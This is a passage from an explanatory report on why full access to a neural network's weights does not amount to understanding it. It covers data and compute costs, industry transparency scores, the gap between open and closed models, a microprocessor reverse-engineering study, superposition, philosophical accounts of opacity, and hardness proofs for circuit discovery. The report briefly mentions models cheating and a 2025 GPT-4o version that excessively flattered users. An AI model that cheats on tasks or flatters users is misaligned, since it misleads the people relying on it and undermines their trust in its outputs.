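The 375B model has about eleven times as many parameters as the 32B model but needs only 14% more storage per token. It is a mixture of experts, in which each layer contains many alternative blocks of weights and uses only a few of them for each token. Adding blocks increases the number of parameters without lengthening the list of numbers passed between layers. The storage figures leave out the units inside each layer, which would add to the total.

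The largest K2-Horizon model was trained on 15.1 trillion tokens in its main training phase. Recording its activations on all of that text, using only the final weights, would take about 11 exabytes. Repeating this for each of the 68 checkpoints would take about 770 exabytes. Nobody can store that much, so researchers have to choose which text, layers and checkpoints to record, and they may choose badly until they know what they are looking for.

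Gemma Scope 2, which Google DeepMind released in December 2025, gives an idea of the resources a real project needs. It is a collection of tools for studying the company's open-weight Gemma 3 models, which have between 270 million and 27 billion parameters. Most of the tools are sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that learn to rewrite a model's activations as sums of a few candidate features. The team trained these on three places in every layer (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025, *Gemma Scope 2*). Each step of training an autoencoder used 4,096 lists of activations, and it took 50,000 steps just to bring the penalty that keeps the features few up to full strength, which comes to about 205 million lists.

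According to Endigest, a site that publishes machine-written summaries, the company's announcement reported about 110 petabytes of stored data and over a trillion trained parameters. The data would fill 5,500 disks of 20 terabytes each. The Gemma models have fewer than 90 billion parameters in total, counting the chat versions separately, so the tools had more than ten times as many parameters as the models they were built to study.

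Google still had to limit what it built. Some of its tools follow a computation across all of a model's layers at once. Without special measures, the size of these tools and the computation they need grow with the square of the number of layers. McDougall and colleagues found ways to reduce the computation but trained these tools only for the two smallest models, with 270 million and 1 billion parameters. They also had an advantage over other users of Gemma, because they could train the autoencoders on text from the same distribution as the model's training text.

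Sharing the results spares other researchers most of this expense. Anyone can browse the Gemma features online at Neuronpedia, whose *Gemma-3-12B* page also links to tools for tracing circuits and steering the model. The National Deep Inference Fabric, funded by the US National Science Foundation, runs large open-weight models on shared machines so that researchers can send it experiments that read or change activations. Such facilities matter most for the largest open models. The 375B model's weights take up 758 gigabytes, and IFM recommends running them on a server with eight high-end graphics processors, which few university groups have to spare. The 0.9B model takes up 2.2 gigabytes and fits on a laptop. Shared facilities can't help with models whose developers won't release the weights.

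### How much companies disclose

The most systematic measure of what developers make public is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which a group of mostly university researchers has published since 2023. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators. There are 34 indicators on the resources used to build a model, such as data and computing power, 30 on the model itself, and 36 on its distribution and use. Seven companies submitted reports on their own practices. The researchers compiled reports for the other six, including Anthropic, DeepSeek and xAI, with some help from AI agents whose findings they checked by hand. Companies could then discuss and clarify their results.

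The average score was about 41 out of 100. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image company Midjourney scored 14. Companies were most secretive about their training data, their training compute, and how people use their models and the effects of that use. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* notes that xAI and Midjourney share nothing about the data they used. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlap with the tests it uses to report performance. Without that information, outside researchers and customers can't tell whether a model solved a problem or reproduced an answer from its training data.

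The average had been 58 in 2024, but part of the fall may come from changes in the method. The researchers rewrote many of the indicators for 2025 and included several companies for the first time, and Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) warns that the comparison needs care. Most of the companies scored in both years also lost points: Amazon lost 2, Anthropic 5, Google 6, OpenAI 14, Meta 29 and Mistral 37. The clearest evidence of growing secrecy is that AI21 Labs disclosed in 2024 how much computation and energy it had used to train its model, but did not in 2025, even though the question had stayed the same.

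The index is only a rough guide to how easily outsiders can study a model, because downloadable weights count for one point in 100, the same as having a policy on bug reports. OpenAI and Anthropic, whose scored models are closed, therefore ended up in the same middle group as Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba, whose scored models anyone can download and inspect. Wan and colleagues found that these three open-weight developers averaged 30 points, compared with 81 for IBM and AI21 Labs, which also release weights. The gap reflects how much the companies disclose about matters such as data, which affects how much an outsider can learn about where a model's behaviour came from.

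The scores are also getting old. According to Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025), they cover OpenAI's o3, Claude 4, Gemini 2.5 and other models their developers have since replaced.

### How far open models lag behind

Closed models would be a smaller obstacle if researchers could study open ones that were nearly as capable. Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson of Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had been about four months behind the best closed ones since January. They used an index that combines many capability tests, on which the gap was 8 points, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) adds that the gap had widened slightly since October 2025.

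Other measurements put the lag higher. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a lag of about seven months on a test of whether models can follow the assembly of IKEA furniture from photographs. *How far behind are open models*, a post on LessWrong, compares public tests with private ones, whose questions developers can't train on, and concludes that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Some of the extra gap could come from hosting companies running poorly configured copies of open models, which perform worse than the originals.

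Even an eight-month lag matters little for most scientific purposes, because a careful study of a model's internals can easily take that long, and newer closed models will be out by the time it ends. The lag matters more for fully open models. IFM compares its largest model, K2-Horizon, with GPT-5.6 Luna and Terra and with Claude Sonnet 5, none of which was its maker's strongest model. K2-Horizon keeps up with them on several tests of office work and tool use but scores 8.6% on research-level physics problems, where the three closed models score between 17% and 23%. A researcher who wants to know how models solve such problems, and how they learned to, has few solved cases from K2-Horizon to study.

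Researchers also can't learn about individual models from an average lag. If Astra rarely cheats because of something particular in its training, they won't find the cause by studying an equally capable open model.

### Experiments that are too expensive to repeat

Scientists usually repeat an experiment before they trust its result. To check that a circuit did not arise by chance in one training run, researchers have to retrain the network with a different random seed, the number that determines the starting weights and often the order of the data.

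The computing time needed depends heavily on the model's size. Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro*, published in November 2026, presents five small, fully open models. The smallest, with 275 million parameters, takes about a day to train on one machine with eight graphics processors. The largest, with 2.7 billion, takes about a week on sixteen such machines. Training the smallest ten times would therefore take one machine about ten days, which many university groups could manage. Training the largest ten times would take sixteen machines about ten weeks.

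By a common rule of thumb, training takes six arithmetic operations per active parameter per token. On that basis, the main training phase of the largest K2-Horizon model took about 26 times as much computation as Olmicro's largest. That phase would last half a year on the same sixteen machines, working equally efficiently. Outsiders can't do this calculation for the leading closed models because the companies don't publish the figures. Assodigitale, summarising a review by Florian Brand and Nathan Lambert, puts the cost of training large models at hundreds of millions to billions of dollars.

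Developers can't afford many full-size runs either. The K2 Team write that the main phase of training uses most of the computation, so they used small experiments to make their key decisions in advance. They chose the learning rates by a rule fitted across model sizes, and the mix of data by predicting how well a full-size model would do on it. They also trained two pairs of models on identical batches of data, which removes one source of accidental difference within each pair. But they trained each model only once, so some of the remaining difference could come from the starting weights.

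The tools for studying networks raise the same problem. Two sparse autoencoders trained on the same activations from different seeds may learn different sets of features. Gemma Scope 2 lets researchers check this, but where McDougall and colleagues provided extra seeds for a type of tool, they did so for only one combination of settings.

Even an unchanged model can give different answers to the same prompt, as the Thinking Machines experiment showed. A researcher with the weights can prevent this by fixing the order in which numbers are added, but a customer of a closed model can't control that order on the company's server. The company might also replace the model with a newer version, or with one that stores its weights less precisely to save money. The transparency index has indicators for whether companies disclose each of these changes. Anyone who studies a closed model therefore has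 to ask each question many times and report averages, and may still be unable to repeat the study a year later.

### Which questions need a frontier model?

Many basic questions about networks can be studied without access to the largest ones. Grokking, superposition (the representation of more features than there are units) and the effect of the learning rate can all be observed in networks that anyone can train. Ai2 built Olmicro for this kind of research. It includes 1,707 checkpoints, most of them saved every 1,000 training steps, and its smallest model scores well above chance on multiple-choice questions. A trend fitted to the four smaller models predicted the fifth model's score to within 0.3 points, when the models' scores ranged from 27 to 57. However, average scores are among the most predictable properties of a network, so this result doesn't establish whether mechanisms found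 in small models carry over to large ones.

Small open models have also improved. Pythia, a suite released in 2023, was for years the standard choice for studying how language models learn, and researchers used its checkpoints to investigate how models memorise text and gain new abilities. But its largest model scored around chance on MMLU, a widely used test of general knowledge, so there was little point in studying how it answered such questions. Researchers can now study this in Olmicro and the smaller K2-Horizon models, whose whole training history is public.

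In *What's the difference*, Liu proposes a division of labour. Academics would find interesting quantities to measure in small models, so that companies would know what to look for in large ones. Companies would then release their models "or at least open-source phenomena". For example, a company could publish a curve showing how some internal quantity changed during training without releasing the weights. The company would give up little, but outsiders would have to trust its measurements, and it would decide which curves to publish.

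Some questions about a large model can't be answered by studying a smaller one. For example, only the developer of a closed model can fully investigate whether it cheats because of its data, its reward system or something else. Abilities that so far only the strongest models have can't be studied in smaller models either. These questions matter a great deal for safety, but they are a small part of what researchers don't understand about networks. Pythia's weights, data and checkpoints have been public since 2023, and its smaller models run on an ordinary computer, so lack of access can't be why nobody has yet completely explained how even one of them produces its predictions.

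## Why is a complete record of a system not an explanation of it?

Researchers have every weight of the Pythia models and still can't fully explain their predictions. One way to find out what they lack is to test their methods on a system that people already understand, where they can compare the results with the truth. Jonas and Kording (2017) did this with a 1970s computer chip in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*

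### A chip studied like a brain

The chip was the MOS 6502, the processor of the Apple I. Engineers had dissolved the casing of several of these chips in acid, photographed the silicon under a microscope, and traced the connections among 3,510 transistors, which are electronic switches. A simulator based on the resulting wiring diagram is accurate enough to run old video games. It gives the state of every transistor and the voltage on every wire, about 1.5 gigabytes of data per second.

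Engineering students learn that such a chip fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it into signals that turn other parts on or off, and carries it out, for example by adding the numbers held in two small stores called registers. The adder consists of logic gates, each made of a few transistors. Jonas and Kording wanted to know whether neuroscientists' standard methods would lead to a description like this one. They used three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the chip's "behaviours". The simulator was too slow for anyone to play the games, so the chip only started each one up.

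In the lesion experiment, they forced one transistor at a time to stay on and checked whether the chip still drew the first frame of each game. This made no difference for 1,565 transistors and stopped all three games for 1,560. Another 200 transistors were necessary for two games, and 186 for just one. A neuroscientist with similar results from a brain might conclude that some cells are specialized for Donkey Kong.

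The chip's transistors carry out simple operations, such as addition, that any program may need, so none of them is specific to Donkey Kong. Suppose one transistor passes on the carry when two digits add up to more than fits in one place. Removing it will stop only the games that need this carry while starting up. Repeating the experiment gives the same result, but that result depends on the games' start-up code as much as on the transistor, and it probably won't hold for a fourth game.

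The other analyses also found real patterns that said little about how the chip works:

| Method | What it found | What engineers know |
|---|---|---|
| Grouping transistors by their wiring | Several "types", arranged in regular patterns | There is only one physical type of transistor |
| Relating each transistor's switching to the brightness of the latest pixel | A few transistors with strong preferences for certain brightness levels | The five examples shown have no direct role in setting brightness |
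| Measuring correlations among 64 transistors | Pairs look almost independent, but the group as a whole does not | The interactions are very simple, although brain recordings give similar statistics |
| Averaging activity over regions of the chip | Rhythms that differ between regions, much like brain waves | The rhythms are by-products of the computation |
| Testing whether one region's past activity helps to predict another's (Granger causality) | Registers influence the accumulator, which holds results, but in Pitfall the accumulator does not influence the registers | The first finding is right and the second is wrong |
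| Summarising all transistors by six signals | Some signals follow the chip's clock or its switching between reading and writing | These signals are real but explain little about how the chip processes information |

Jonas and Kording already had complete data on the chip, so more data would not have helped. They suggest three things that would have. The first is control over the exact code the chip runs, so that an experiment can isolate a single operation. The second is a better theory, because someone who knew that processors contain adders could have searched for one. The third is methods designed explicitly to find parts nested within larger parts.

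"Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" warns against generalising too readily from a processor to a brain, which works far more slowly, does far more at once, and has cells with several orders of magnitude more inputs than a transistor. The study also used classic methods, and newer ones might do better. For trained networks, a more important limit is that the processor ran only three games. Researchers can give a network any input, including one designed to isolate a single operation, so the experiment probably understates what full access can achieve.

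Even so, the results apply to networks, because the methods are often the same. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of linear probes, simple classifiers trained to read a property from a network's activations. These are essentially the same as multi-voxel pattern analysis, an established way of reading information from brain scans. The lesions are a form of ablation. If ablating one unit in a language model harms its French grammar but nothing else tested, the unit is not necessarily a French grammar unit, for the same reason that the chip has no Donkey Kong transistors.

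### Testing the tools on networks

In *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks* (2022), Grace Lindsay argues that neuroscientists should test their methods on trained networks. Networks resemble brains more closely than a chip does, because their units add up weighted inputs and they learn their tasks. A failed analysis is also harder to excuse in a network. A neuroscientist with a puzzling result can blame an unrecorded brain region or a change in the animal's state, but someone who has every activation of a network has to conclude that the analysis fell short.

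Lindsay considers it an advantage, when testing a method on a trained network, that nobody knows in advance how the network works. People who already know the answer may reach it with a method that would not have led anyone else there, and they may favour methods that find only the simple mechanisms they expect. She would judge a method by what she calls experimentally validated understanding. Researchers use the method to form a hypothesis about the network, predict the result of a new experiment from that hypothesis, and run the experiment to see whether the prediction is correct.

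This procedure would have exposed the mistake about the Donkey Kong transistors. If a transistor serves only that game, other games should run without it, and testing one more game could refute this. But a correct prediction is weaker evidence than a failed one, because two different mechanisms can lead to the same prediction. In a system with a known mechanism, researchers can detect when a wrong explanation has made a correct prediction, so there is a good case for using both kinds of test.

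Experiments on networks had already cast doubt on a popular way of studying the brain. For decades neuroscientists have looked for cells that respond strongly to one kind of stimulus and assumed that these cells matter most for processing it. In networks, researchers can directly measure how much this selectivity matters for performance. According to Lindsay, several studies found that it mattered much less than the neuroscience literature would suggest, and that strong selectivity sometimes went with worse performance. She attributes the emphasis on single cells partly to the years when neuroscientists could record only one cell at a time.

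Lindsay accepts that a trained network may have no satisfying simple description, but she thinks it reasonable to expect some description shorter than a list of all its weights and activations. If a thorough effort failed to find one, neuroscientists would have to ask why they expect to find one for the brain.

### Known equations without a complete theory

Physicists have met the same problem in turbulence, the irregular swirling of a fast-moving fluid. Physicists who simulate a fluid have complete access to it, although Liu contrasts physicists' limited instruments with the complete access that AI researchers have. They have also known the governing equations since the nineteenth century. The simulation that Yeung describes in *Forced isotropic turbulence at Taylor-scale Reynolds number 2500* represents a cube of fluid with 32,768 points along each edge, or about 35 trillion in all. One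 snapshot of its velocities is public. *Analyses of extreme-scale turbulence datasets in short simulations of forced isotropic turbulence* puts the size of a single snapshot at a quarter of a petabyte or more.

What physicists lack is a way to get from the equations to some of the simplest regularities in the data. Take two points a distance r apart, measure the difference between their velocities, raise its size to the power p, and average over many pairs of points. Over a wide range of distances the result follows a rule,

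S_p(r) ∝ r^ζ_p

where ζ_p is a fixed number for each p. An argument that Andrei Kolmogorov published in 1941 gives ζ_p = p/3, so for p = 6 doubling the distance should multiply the average by 2² = 4. Measurements give a smaller increase, and physicists call such departures anomalous scaling. Anyone with the data can estimate the exponents. But according to Mailybaev (2026), in *First-principles perturbative theory of anomalous scaling in a stochastic shell model*, deriving them from the equations of motion "remains a central problem". Mailybaev derives them for a much simplified model of turbulence, under the condition that its random fluctuations are weak.

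Physicists don't agree on what would count as solving turbulence. *What is isotropic turbulence and why is it important?* (2024) points out that they would first need a consensus on what the problem is. *Resource Letter TF-1*, a guide to the literature, suggests the modest standard that computers can reproduce the most important experimental results. Physicists gradually came to regard the theory of liquids as solved on that basis, and they may one day take the same view of turbulence.

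Anyone with a trained network's weights can run it and reproduce its behaviour. If that counted as an explanation, every trained network would already be explained. People who say that nobody understands networks must therefore want something more, such as a short account of how the network gets its answers or a way to predict them without running it.

Turbulence may be easier to understand than a neural network in one respect. Every part of the fluid obeys the same equation with the same few constants, so a few averages can describe much of the flow. A network's weights differ from place to place, and each may contribute to something different. But a network performs a task, which gives researchers some idea of what to look for.

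### Three features in two dimensions

A list of activations may also fail to show what a network represents, because the network's features need not match its units. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated this in networks small enough to understand fully. Its central idea is that a feature corresponds to a direction in the space of activations. With two units, the activations form a point on a plane, and a direction is an arrow from the origin.

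Two features fit on a plane without disturbing each other if their arrows are at right angles. Three features, A, B and C, don't, but they can share the plane if their arrows are 120 degrees apart:

A = (1, 0)

B = (−0.5, 0.87)

C = (−0.5, −0.87)

To represent A, the network sets its two units to (1, 0). A later layer reads each feature by multiplying the activations by the numbers in that feature's arrow and adding the results. The reading for A is 1 × 1 + 0 × 0 = 1. The reading for B is 1 × (−0.5) + 0 × 0.87 = −0.5. The reading for C is also −0.5, because both arrows are 120 degrees from A's and the cosine of 120 degrees is −0.5. These false readings for B and C are called interference. ReLU sets them to zero because they are negative.

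| Active features | Unit 1, unit 2 | Readings for A, B, C | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 0 | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| A and B | 0.5, 0.87 | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| A, B and C | 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

The scheme works perfectly when only one feature is active. With two active, both readings fall by half, and with all three, the activations cancel, as if no feature were present. The scheme therefore suits sparse features, which are rarely active. If each feature is independently active 5% of the time, two or more are active together in about 0.7% of cases, compared with half of all cases if each is active half the time.

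Elhage and colleagues found that networks learn such arrangements through training alone. They trained a network with two hidden units to store five features of unequal importance. When the features were usually active, the network stored only the two most important, at right angles. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions, and when each was absent 90% of the time, it stored all five as a pentagon. The number of directions almost at right angles to one another can grow exponentially with the number of hidden units, so larger layers have room for many more features.

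The small example also shows why single units make poor objects of study. Unit 1 is 1 for A and −0.5 for both B and C, so its value alone can't distinguish B from C. Fixing it at 0 erases A and reduces the correct readings for B and C from 1 to 0.75. A researcher might reasonably conclude that unit 1 is the unit for A, though B and C also depend on it.

If we rotate all three arrows by 30 degrees, both where the network writes the features and where it reads them, every reading in the table stays the same, so the network computes exactly what it did before. But A is now (0.87, 0.5), B is (−0.87, 0.5) and C is (0, −1). Ablating unit 1 leaves C unchanged and makes A and B impossible to tell apart, since both become (0, 0.5). The same experiment therefore gives unit 1 a different role in an equivalent network. The angles between the arrows stay the same, but nobody can see them in the record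 of one unit.

The architecture of a real network sometimes makes features more likely to line up with units. If the network applies ReLU to each unit separately, rotating the activations would change the computation, so the units' axes are special. Many neurons in the early layers of InceptionV1 do match recognisable features, such as curves, but others respond to several unrelated things. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes a neuron that might respond to city names, date formats and programming terms, and explains that training can produce feature directions that don't match the axes the architecture provides.

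It is still unclear how much superposition explains about large language models. Elhage and colleagues wrote that it was very unclear what would generalise from their toy models to real networks, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still calls superposition a hypothesis, "not an established fact". Researchers also have no agreed definition of a feature. Elhage and colleagues considered defining it as any function of the input, but that would include arbitrary mixtures such as "cat plus car". They also considered defining it as a property that people can understand, but that would exclude properties people haven't discovered yet. They settled provisionally on a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron. Tools such as sparse autoencoders are meant to find the directions automatically, but someone still has to decide what counts as a feature.

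### What philosophers mean by opacity

Philosophers call the gap between having access to a system and understanding it opacity. Paul Humphreys calls a process epistemically opaque when a scientist cannot know all the factors that bear on the conclusions drawn from it. Florian Boge divides the idea further, into opacity about how a network changes in response to data and opacity about what it has learned. John Zerilli distinguishes models that a person can take in all at once from those they can only inspect step by step.

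Søgaard (2024), in *On the Opacity of Deep Neural Networks*, asks which properties of networks are responsible. He defines a network as inference-opaque if experts who inspect it can't say why, in general, it gives a certain output for a certain input. It is training-opaque if they can't say how its weights came from the training data. He then considers five properties that other writers have blamed:

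- size
- continuity, or the use of continuous rather than discrete values
- nonlinearity
- instrumentality, or the use of internal quantities with no assigned meaning
- incrementality, or learning from one small batch of data after another

To test whether a property is enough to make a model opaque, Søgaard adds it to a model that everyone considers easy to understand, such as a small decision tree, which is a short list of nested if-then questions. Nonlinearity isn't enough, because decision trees are already nonlinear and small ones are clear. Continuity isn't enough, because people readily understand a rule about being taller than a certain height. Instrumentality isn't enough either, since scientists routinely use invented quantities without confusion. But a tree with a million questions is more than anyone can follow, even if each question is simple. Søgaard concludes that size is enough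 to make a model inference-opaque, and he hasn't found any small model that is inference-opaque.

In his view, training-opacity comes instead from learning incrementally. Even a network with two weights may end up with values that depend on the order in which it saw its examples, and usually nobody records that order. Incremental training is therefore enough to cause this opacity, unless it is guaranteed to reach the same result by any route. Fully open models reduce this opacity because their training order is public, but an enormous record of small adjustments is still hard to explain.

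Engineers understand the 6502 chip, even though nobody can keep its 3,510 transistors in mind, because its designers built it from a few kinds of module used repeatedly. Large size therefore seems to prevent understanding only when no one has a good summary of the system. Søgaard suggests looking for a smaller model that imitates the large one, which means balancing size against accuracy. He notes that some pruning methods can remove 95% of a network's weights with little loss of performance, but a network with a million weights would still have 50,000 left.

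*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* points out that interpretability researchers work in the opposite direction from natural scientists, who start with observations and look for mathematics that describes them. Interpretability researchers start with the complete mathematics of a network and have to make observations to find out what it does. They know everything about what Marr called the implementation, which in a network is matrix multiplication, but they want to know the algorithm. They have to propose the algorithm's features and then look for them, as physicists did with subatomic particles. Compression alone won't supply the algorithm, because a zip file is shorter than the original but no easier to understand. The paper conjectures that people can understand the algorithms networks learn when they generalise, an assumption it calls the Principle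 of Explanatory Optimism.

### The complex-systems argument

*The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, a 2025 guest article in AI Frontiers, rejects this assumption. It argues that large networks are complex systems, with huge numbers of parts joined by weak nonlinear connections, and that such systems have properties that smaller collections of the same parts lack. Scientists rarely study complex systems from the bottom up. Meteorologists don't follow every molecule of air, and few psychologists explain a decision by adding up the contributions of neurons.

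The author also argues that the explanations people want are probably too short to capture what an advanced model does. The model's weights take up terabytes, while people want an explanation about a paragraph long, which is less than a kilobyte and at least a billion times smaller. If a paragraph were enough, the author suggests, engineers could presumably have built a much smaller model. A summary also has to leave out rare cases, and these are often where a model is dangerous. The author recommends studying patterns of activity across many neurons instead, and supports the argument by listing interpretability methods that looked promising but later disappointed.

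If the argument from length applied to every kind of explanation, it would rule out good short ones. A paragraph is enough to explain how the 6502 carries out instructions, though it could not list enough transistors to build the chip. The explanation is useful because it leaves out most of the chip. The point about rare cases is harder to answer. A programmer would not learn from that paragraph that one rarely used instruction was faulty, and anyone responsible for a model's safety needs to know about comparable faults in the model.

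In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (Potts, 2025), Stanford interpretability researcher Christopher Potts argues against the view that complex models can't be understood. He says networks are "closed, deterministic systems that we designed and built ourselves", so understanding them should be much easier than understanding living things, a task that doesn't seem to daunt biologists. If current methods don't work, he would look for better ones. He also disputes that interpretability research has a poor record, citing cases where studying a network's internals led to better models. For example, he says the discovery of induction heads, parts of a language model that continue repeated patterns, led to better state space models, a different kind of architecture.

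The first half of this reply is weak. The simulated 6502 is also closed and deterministic, yet the standard methods failed on it. People designed a language model's architecture and learning rule, but not the algorithm it learned. The comparison with biology is more persuasive. Biologists can explain how a heart pumps blood without a complete account of the animal, and a partial explanation of a network could also be useful. Potts admits that this has done little for safety so far. When a version of GPT-4o began to flatter users excessively in 2025, OpenAI noticed the problem from the model's behaviour and corrected it by changing its training and instructions. As far as the public knows, circuit analysis played no part.

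*Giant (In)scrutable Matrices* argues that the difficulty lies in the subject matter rather than the matrices, which suggests a different answer. Researchers have worked out how some small networks that show grokking solve their tasks, and those networks consist of the same kind of matrices as GPT-4. Image networks are in between in difficulty. Their early layers detect lines, and later layers detect curves, then eyes and faces. Text covers far more than images do.

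On this view, most of a terabyte-sized model could be content, as most of an encyclopedia is, and there might still be a short account of how the model stores and uses that content. The evidence is suggestive at best, because the networks with narrow subjects are usually also the small ones, so they fit Søgaard's explanation equally well. Researchers could test the two explanations by training networks of the same size on subjects of very different breadth and comparing how easy each network is to analyze.

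### The irreducibility argument

A more radical objection is that there may be no shortcut to predicting what a network will do. Dean Ball argues this in Hyperdimensional's *On AI "Black Boxes"*, using physicist Stephen Wolfram's idea of computational irreducibility. A process is computationally irreducible if nobody can predict its outcome with less work than it takes to run it.

The training of a single weight shows what the opposite looks like. In the example where a network had to learn to turn 2 into 6, the weight moved from 1 to 2.6 and then to 2.92. Each step removes 80% of the remaining distance to 3, so after t steps

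θ(t) = 3 − 2 × 0.2^t

and anyone can calculate the weight after 100 steps without going through the other 99. For an irreducible process there is no such formula, even if the rule for each step is simple and completely known.

Ball argues that networks are likely to be irreducible because nobody designed them to be understood, and training keeps whatever works. Wolfram suggests that if engineers required every step to make sense to people, they would lose access to the irreducible processes that make machine learning powerful. If so, there would be a trade-off between how capable a network is and how well anyone can understand it. Ball still expects networks to become fairly, perhaps very, predictable, but not perfectly so.

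Olah worries that some features are so rare that researchers may never be able to identify them, and he compares these features to dark matter. Researchers can see the weights that produce a feature, but to recognise it they generally need examples of inputs that activate it. If a feature is active once in ten billion tokens, and the model produces a megabyte of activations per token, they would have to search about ten petabytes of activations to find one example.

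Potts also responds to the view that faithful explanations of complex systems must grow too complex to use. He grants that current methods may not provide the necessary insight, but he sees that as a reason to develop others. His optimism doesn't show that a shortcut exists. The networks that researchers already understand are better evidence, because the same trial-and-error process produced them. Training on an arithmetic task can evidently lead to a mechanism that people understand. If training on all human writing doesn't, the reason may again be the subject matter.

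An irreducible process may still have an explanation, because irreducibility only rules out shortcuts to predicting exactly what the process will do, and an explanation can be much less exact. Nobody can forecast where each eddy in a turbulent fluid will be without simulating the fluid, but the average velocity differences between points still follow a simple rule. Similarly, there may be no shortcut to predicting a network's exact words, but the network could still have regularities that researchers can discover and use. Neither Ball nor Wolfram proves that language models are irreducible. Computer scientists have proved that some precisely defined interpretability tasks are computationally hard, but those results depend on exactly what a researcher requires of an explanation.

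## Are there proven limits on reverse-engineering a network?

Computer scientists have proved hardness results about searching for circuits in a network. These results apply even when a researcher has every weight, so they are directly relevant to whether access makes a network easy to understand. Other results address whether a network has only one correct explanation.

### What makes a problem hard

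Suppose a researcher wants to find the smallest part of a 1,000-unit network that can do a certain job by itself. Each unit is either in the part or out of it, so every extra unit doubles the number of candidates, and 1,000 units give 2¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰¹. A computer checking a billion billion candidates every second since the Big Bang would have checked fewer than 10³⁶ by now.

A problem can be easy to solve even if it has a huge number of candidate solutions. A road map contains an astronomical number of routes between two cities, but navigation software quickly finds the shortest because it can rule out most routes without examining them. Computer scientists call a problem tractable if some method solves it in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. For example, a method that takes n² steps for n units needs a million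 steps for 1,000 units and four million for 2,000.

For other problems, nobody knows a fast method. One example is deciding whether a group of people contains a clique of size k, meaning k people who are all friends with one another. Checking a proposed clique is quick, but finding one may require trying a vast number of combinations. NP is the class of problems whose solutions are quick to check. A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for it would lead to fast methods for everything in NP, and NP-complete if it also belongs to NP. The clique problem is NP-complete. Most computer scientists believe that no fast method exists for any NP-hard problem. This conjecture, known as P ≠ NP, is unproven, but proofs that a problem is intractable usually assume it.

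### From cliques to circuits

Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2024) proved in *Complexity-Theoretic Limits on the Promises of Artificial Neural Network Reverse-Engineering* that finding the smallest circuit for a behaviour is NP-hard. They studied multilayer perceptrons, plain networks of fully connected layers, which also form part of most language models. They define a circuit as any subset of the units together with the connections among them. A circuit is locally sufficient if, with everything else removed, it gives the same output as the whole network on a particular input, and globally sufficient if it does so on every possible input.

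In the exclusive-or network, removing the hidden unit h₂ changes the output on the input (1,1) but not on (1,0). A circuit that keeps only h₁ is therefore locally sufficient for (1,0), but a globally sufficient circuit must include both hidden units.

The proof turns any clique problem into a network. Suppose Ann, Ben and Cat are all friends with one another, and Dan is friends only with Cat. The corresponding network has one unit for each of the four people, one for each of the four friendships, and two more, making ten. Its weights are such that it has a sufficient circuit of

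k(k − 1)/2 + k + 2

units exactly when k people are all friends. For k = 3 this comes to 3 + 3 + 2 = 8 units, for the three friendships, the three friends and the two extra units. Anyone with a fast method for finding the smallest sufficient circuit in every network could therefore find cliques quickly too, and so solve every other problem in NP.

In a second paper, *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025), the same researchers worked through many other questions that people ask about circuits. The main results are:

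| What the researcher wants | For given inputs | For every possible input |
|---|---|---|
| A sufficient circuit of at most a certain size | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| The number of such circuits | #P-complete | #P-hard |
| A small set of units whose removal changes the output | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| A small set of units that produces a chosen output when patched | NP-complete | NP-hard |
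| A small set of units that overlaps every sufficient circuit | NP-hard | NP-hard |
| Proof that removing a few units from a chosen group never matters | coNP-complete | coNP-hard |
| A sufficient circuit with at least one unit it can't do without | Polynomial time | Open |
| Units that respond to one set of inputs and not to another | Polynomial time | Open |

#P is a class of counting problems, and coNP is the mirror image of NP, in which counterexamples are quick to check. Σ₂ᵖ is a class above NP. To check a proposed globally sufficient circuit, a researcher may have to compare it with the network on every possible input, and a network with only 100 on-off inputs has about 10³⁰ of them. Adolfi and colleagues think this gap between local and global questions partly explains "interpretability illusions", in which a circuit matches the model on a test set and then departs from it on other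 inputs.

Researchers have a better chance of answering the NP-complete questions in practice, because they can translate these questions into a standard logic problem called satisfiability, or SAT. SAT solvers aren't guaranteed to be fast, but they often work well on large problems.

Finding circuits remains hard even if the network is shallow or the circuits are small. A 1,000-unit network contains about 2.6 × 10²³ sets of ten units. If a second widely believed conjecture is true, no method can limit the work to the same fixed power of the network's size for every circuit size.

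Accepting an approximate answer helps little. For the smallest sufficient circuit, the two papers rule out fast methods that always come within a fixed number of units of the minimum, and fast methods that come as close to it in percentage terms as the user likes. They also rule out three kinds of method that may occasionally fail or run slowly. They do not rule out a fast method that always stays within some fixed multiple of the minimum, such as double.

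### What a fast method can still find

The tractable version of the circuit problem is to find what Adolfi and colleagues call a quasi-minimal circuit. This circuit must reproduce the behaviour and contain at least one known unit whose removal stops it from doing so, but it may also contain any number of useless units.

A binary search finds one quickly. The search puts the 1,000 units in any order and keeps only the first m. With m = 0 the circuit fails, and with m = 1,000 it works, so somewhere in between, adding one unit must turn a failing circuit into a working one. Each test checks the midpoint of the remaining range and halves that range, so the search finds such a unit in about ten tests.

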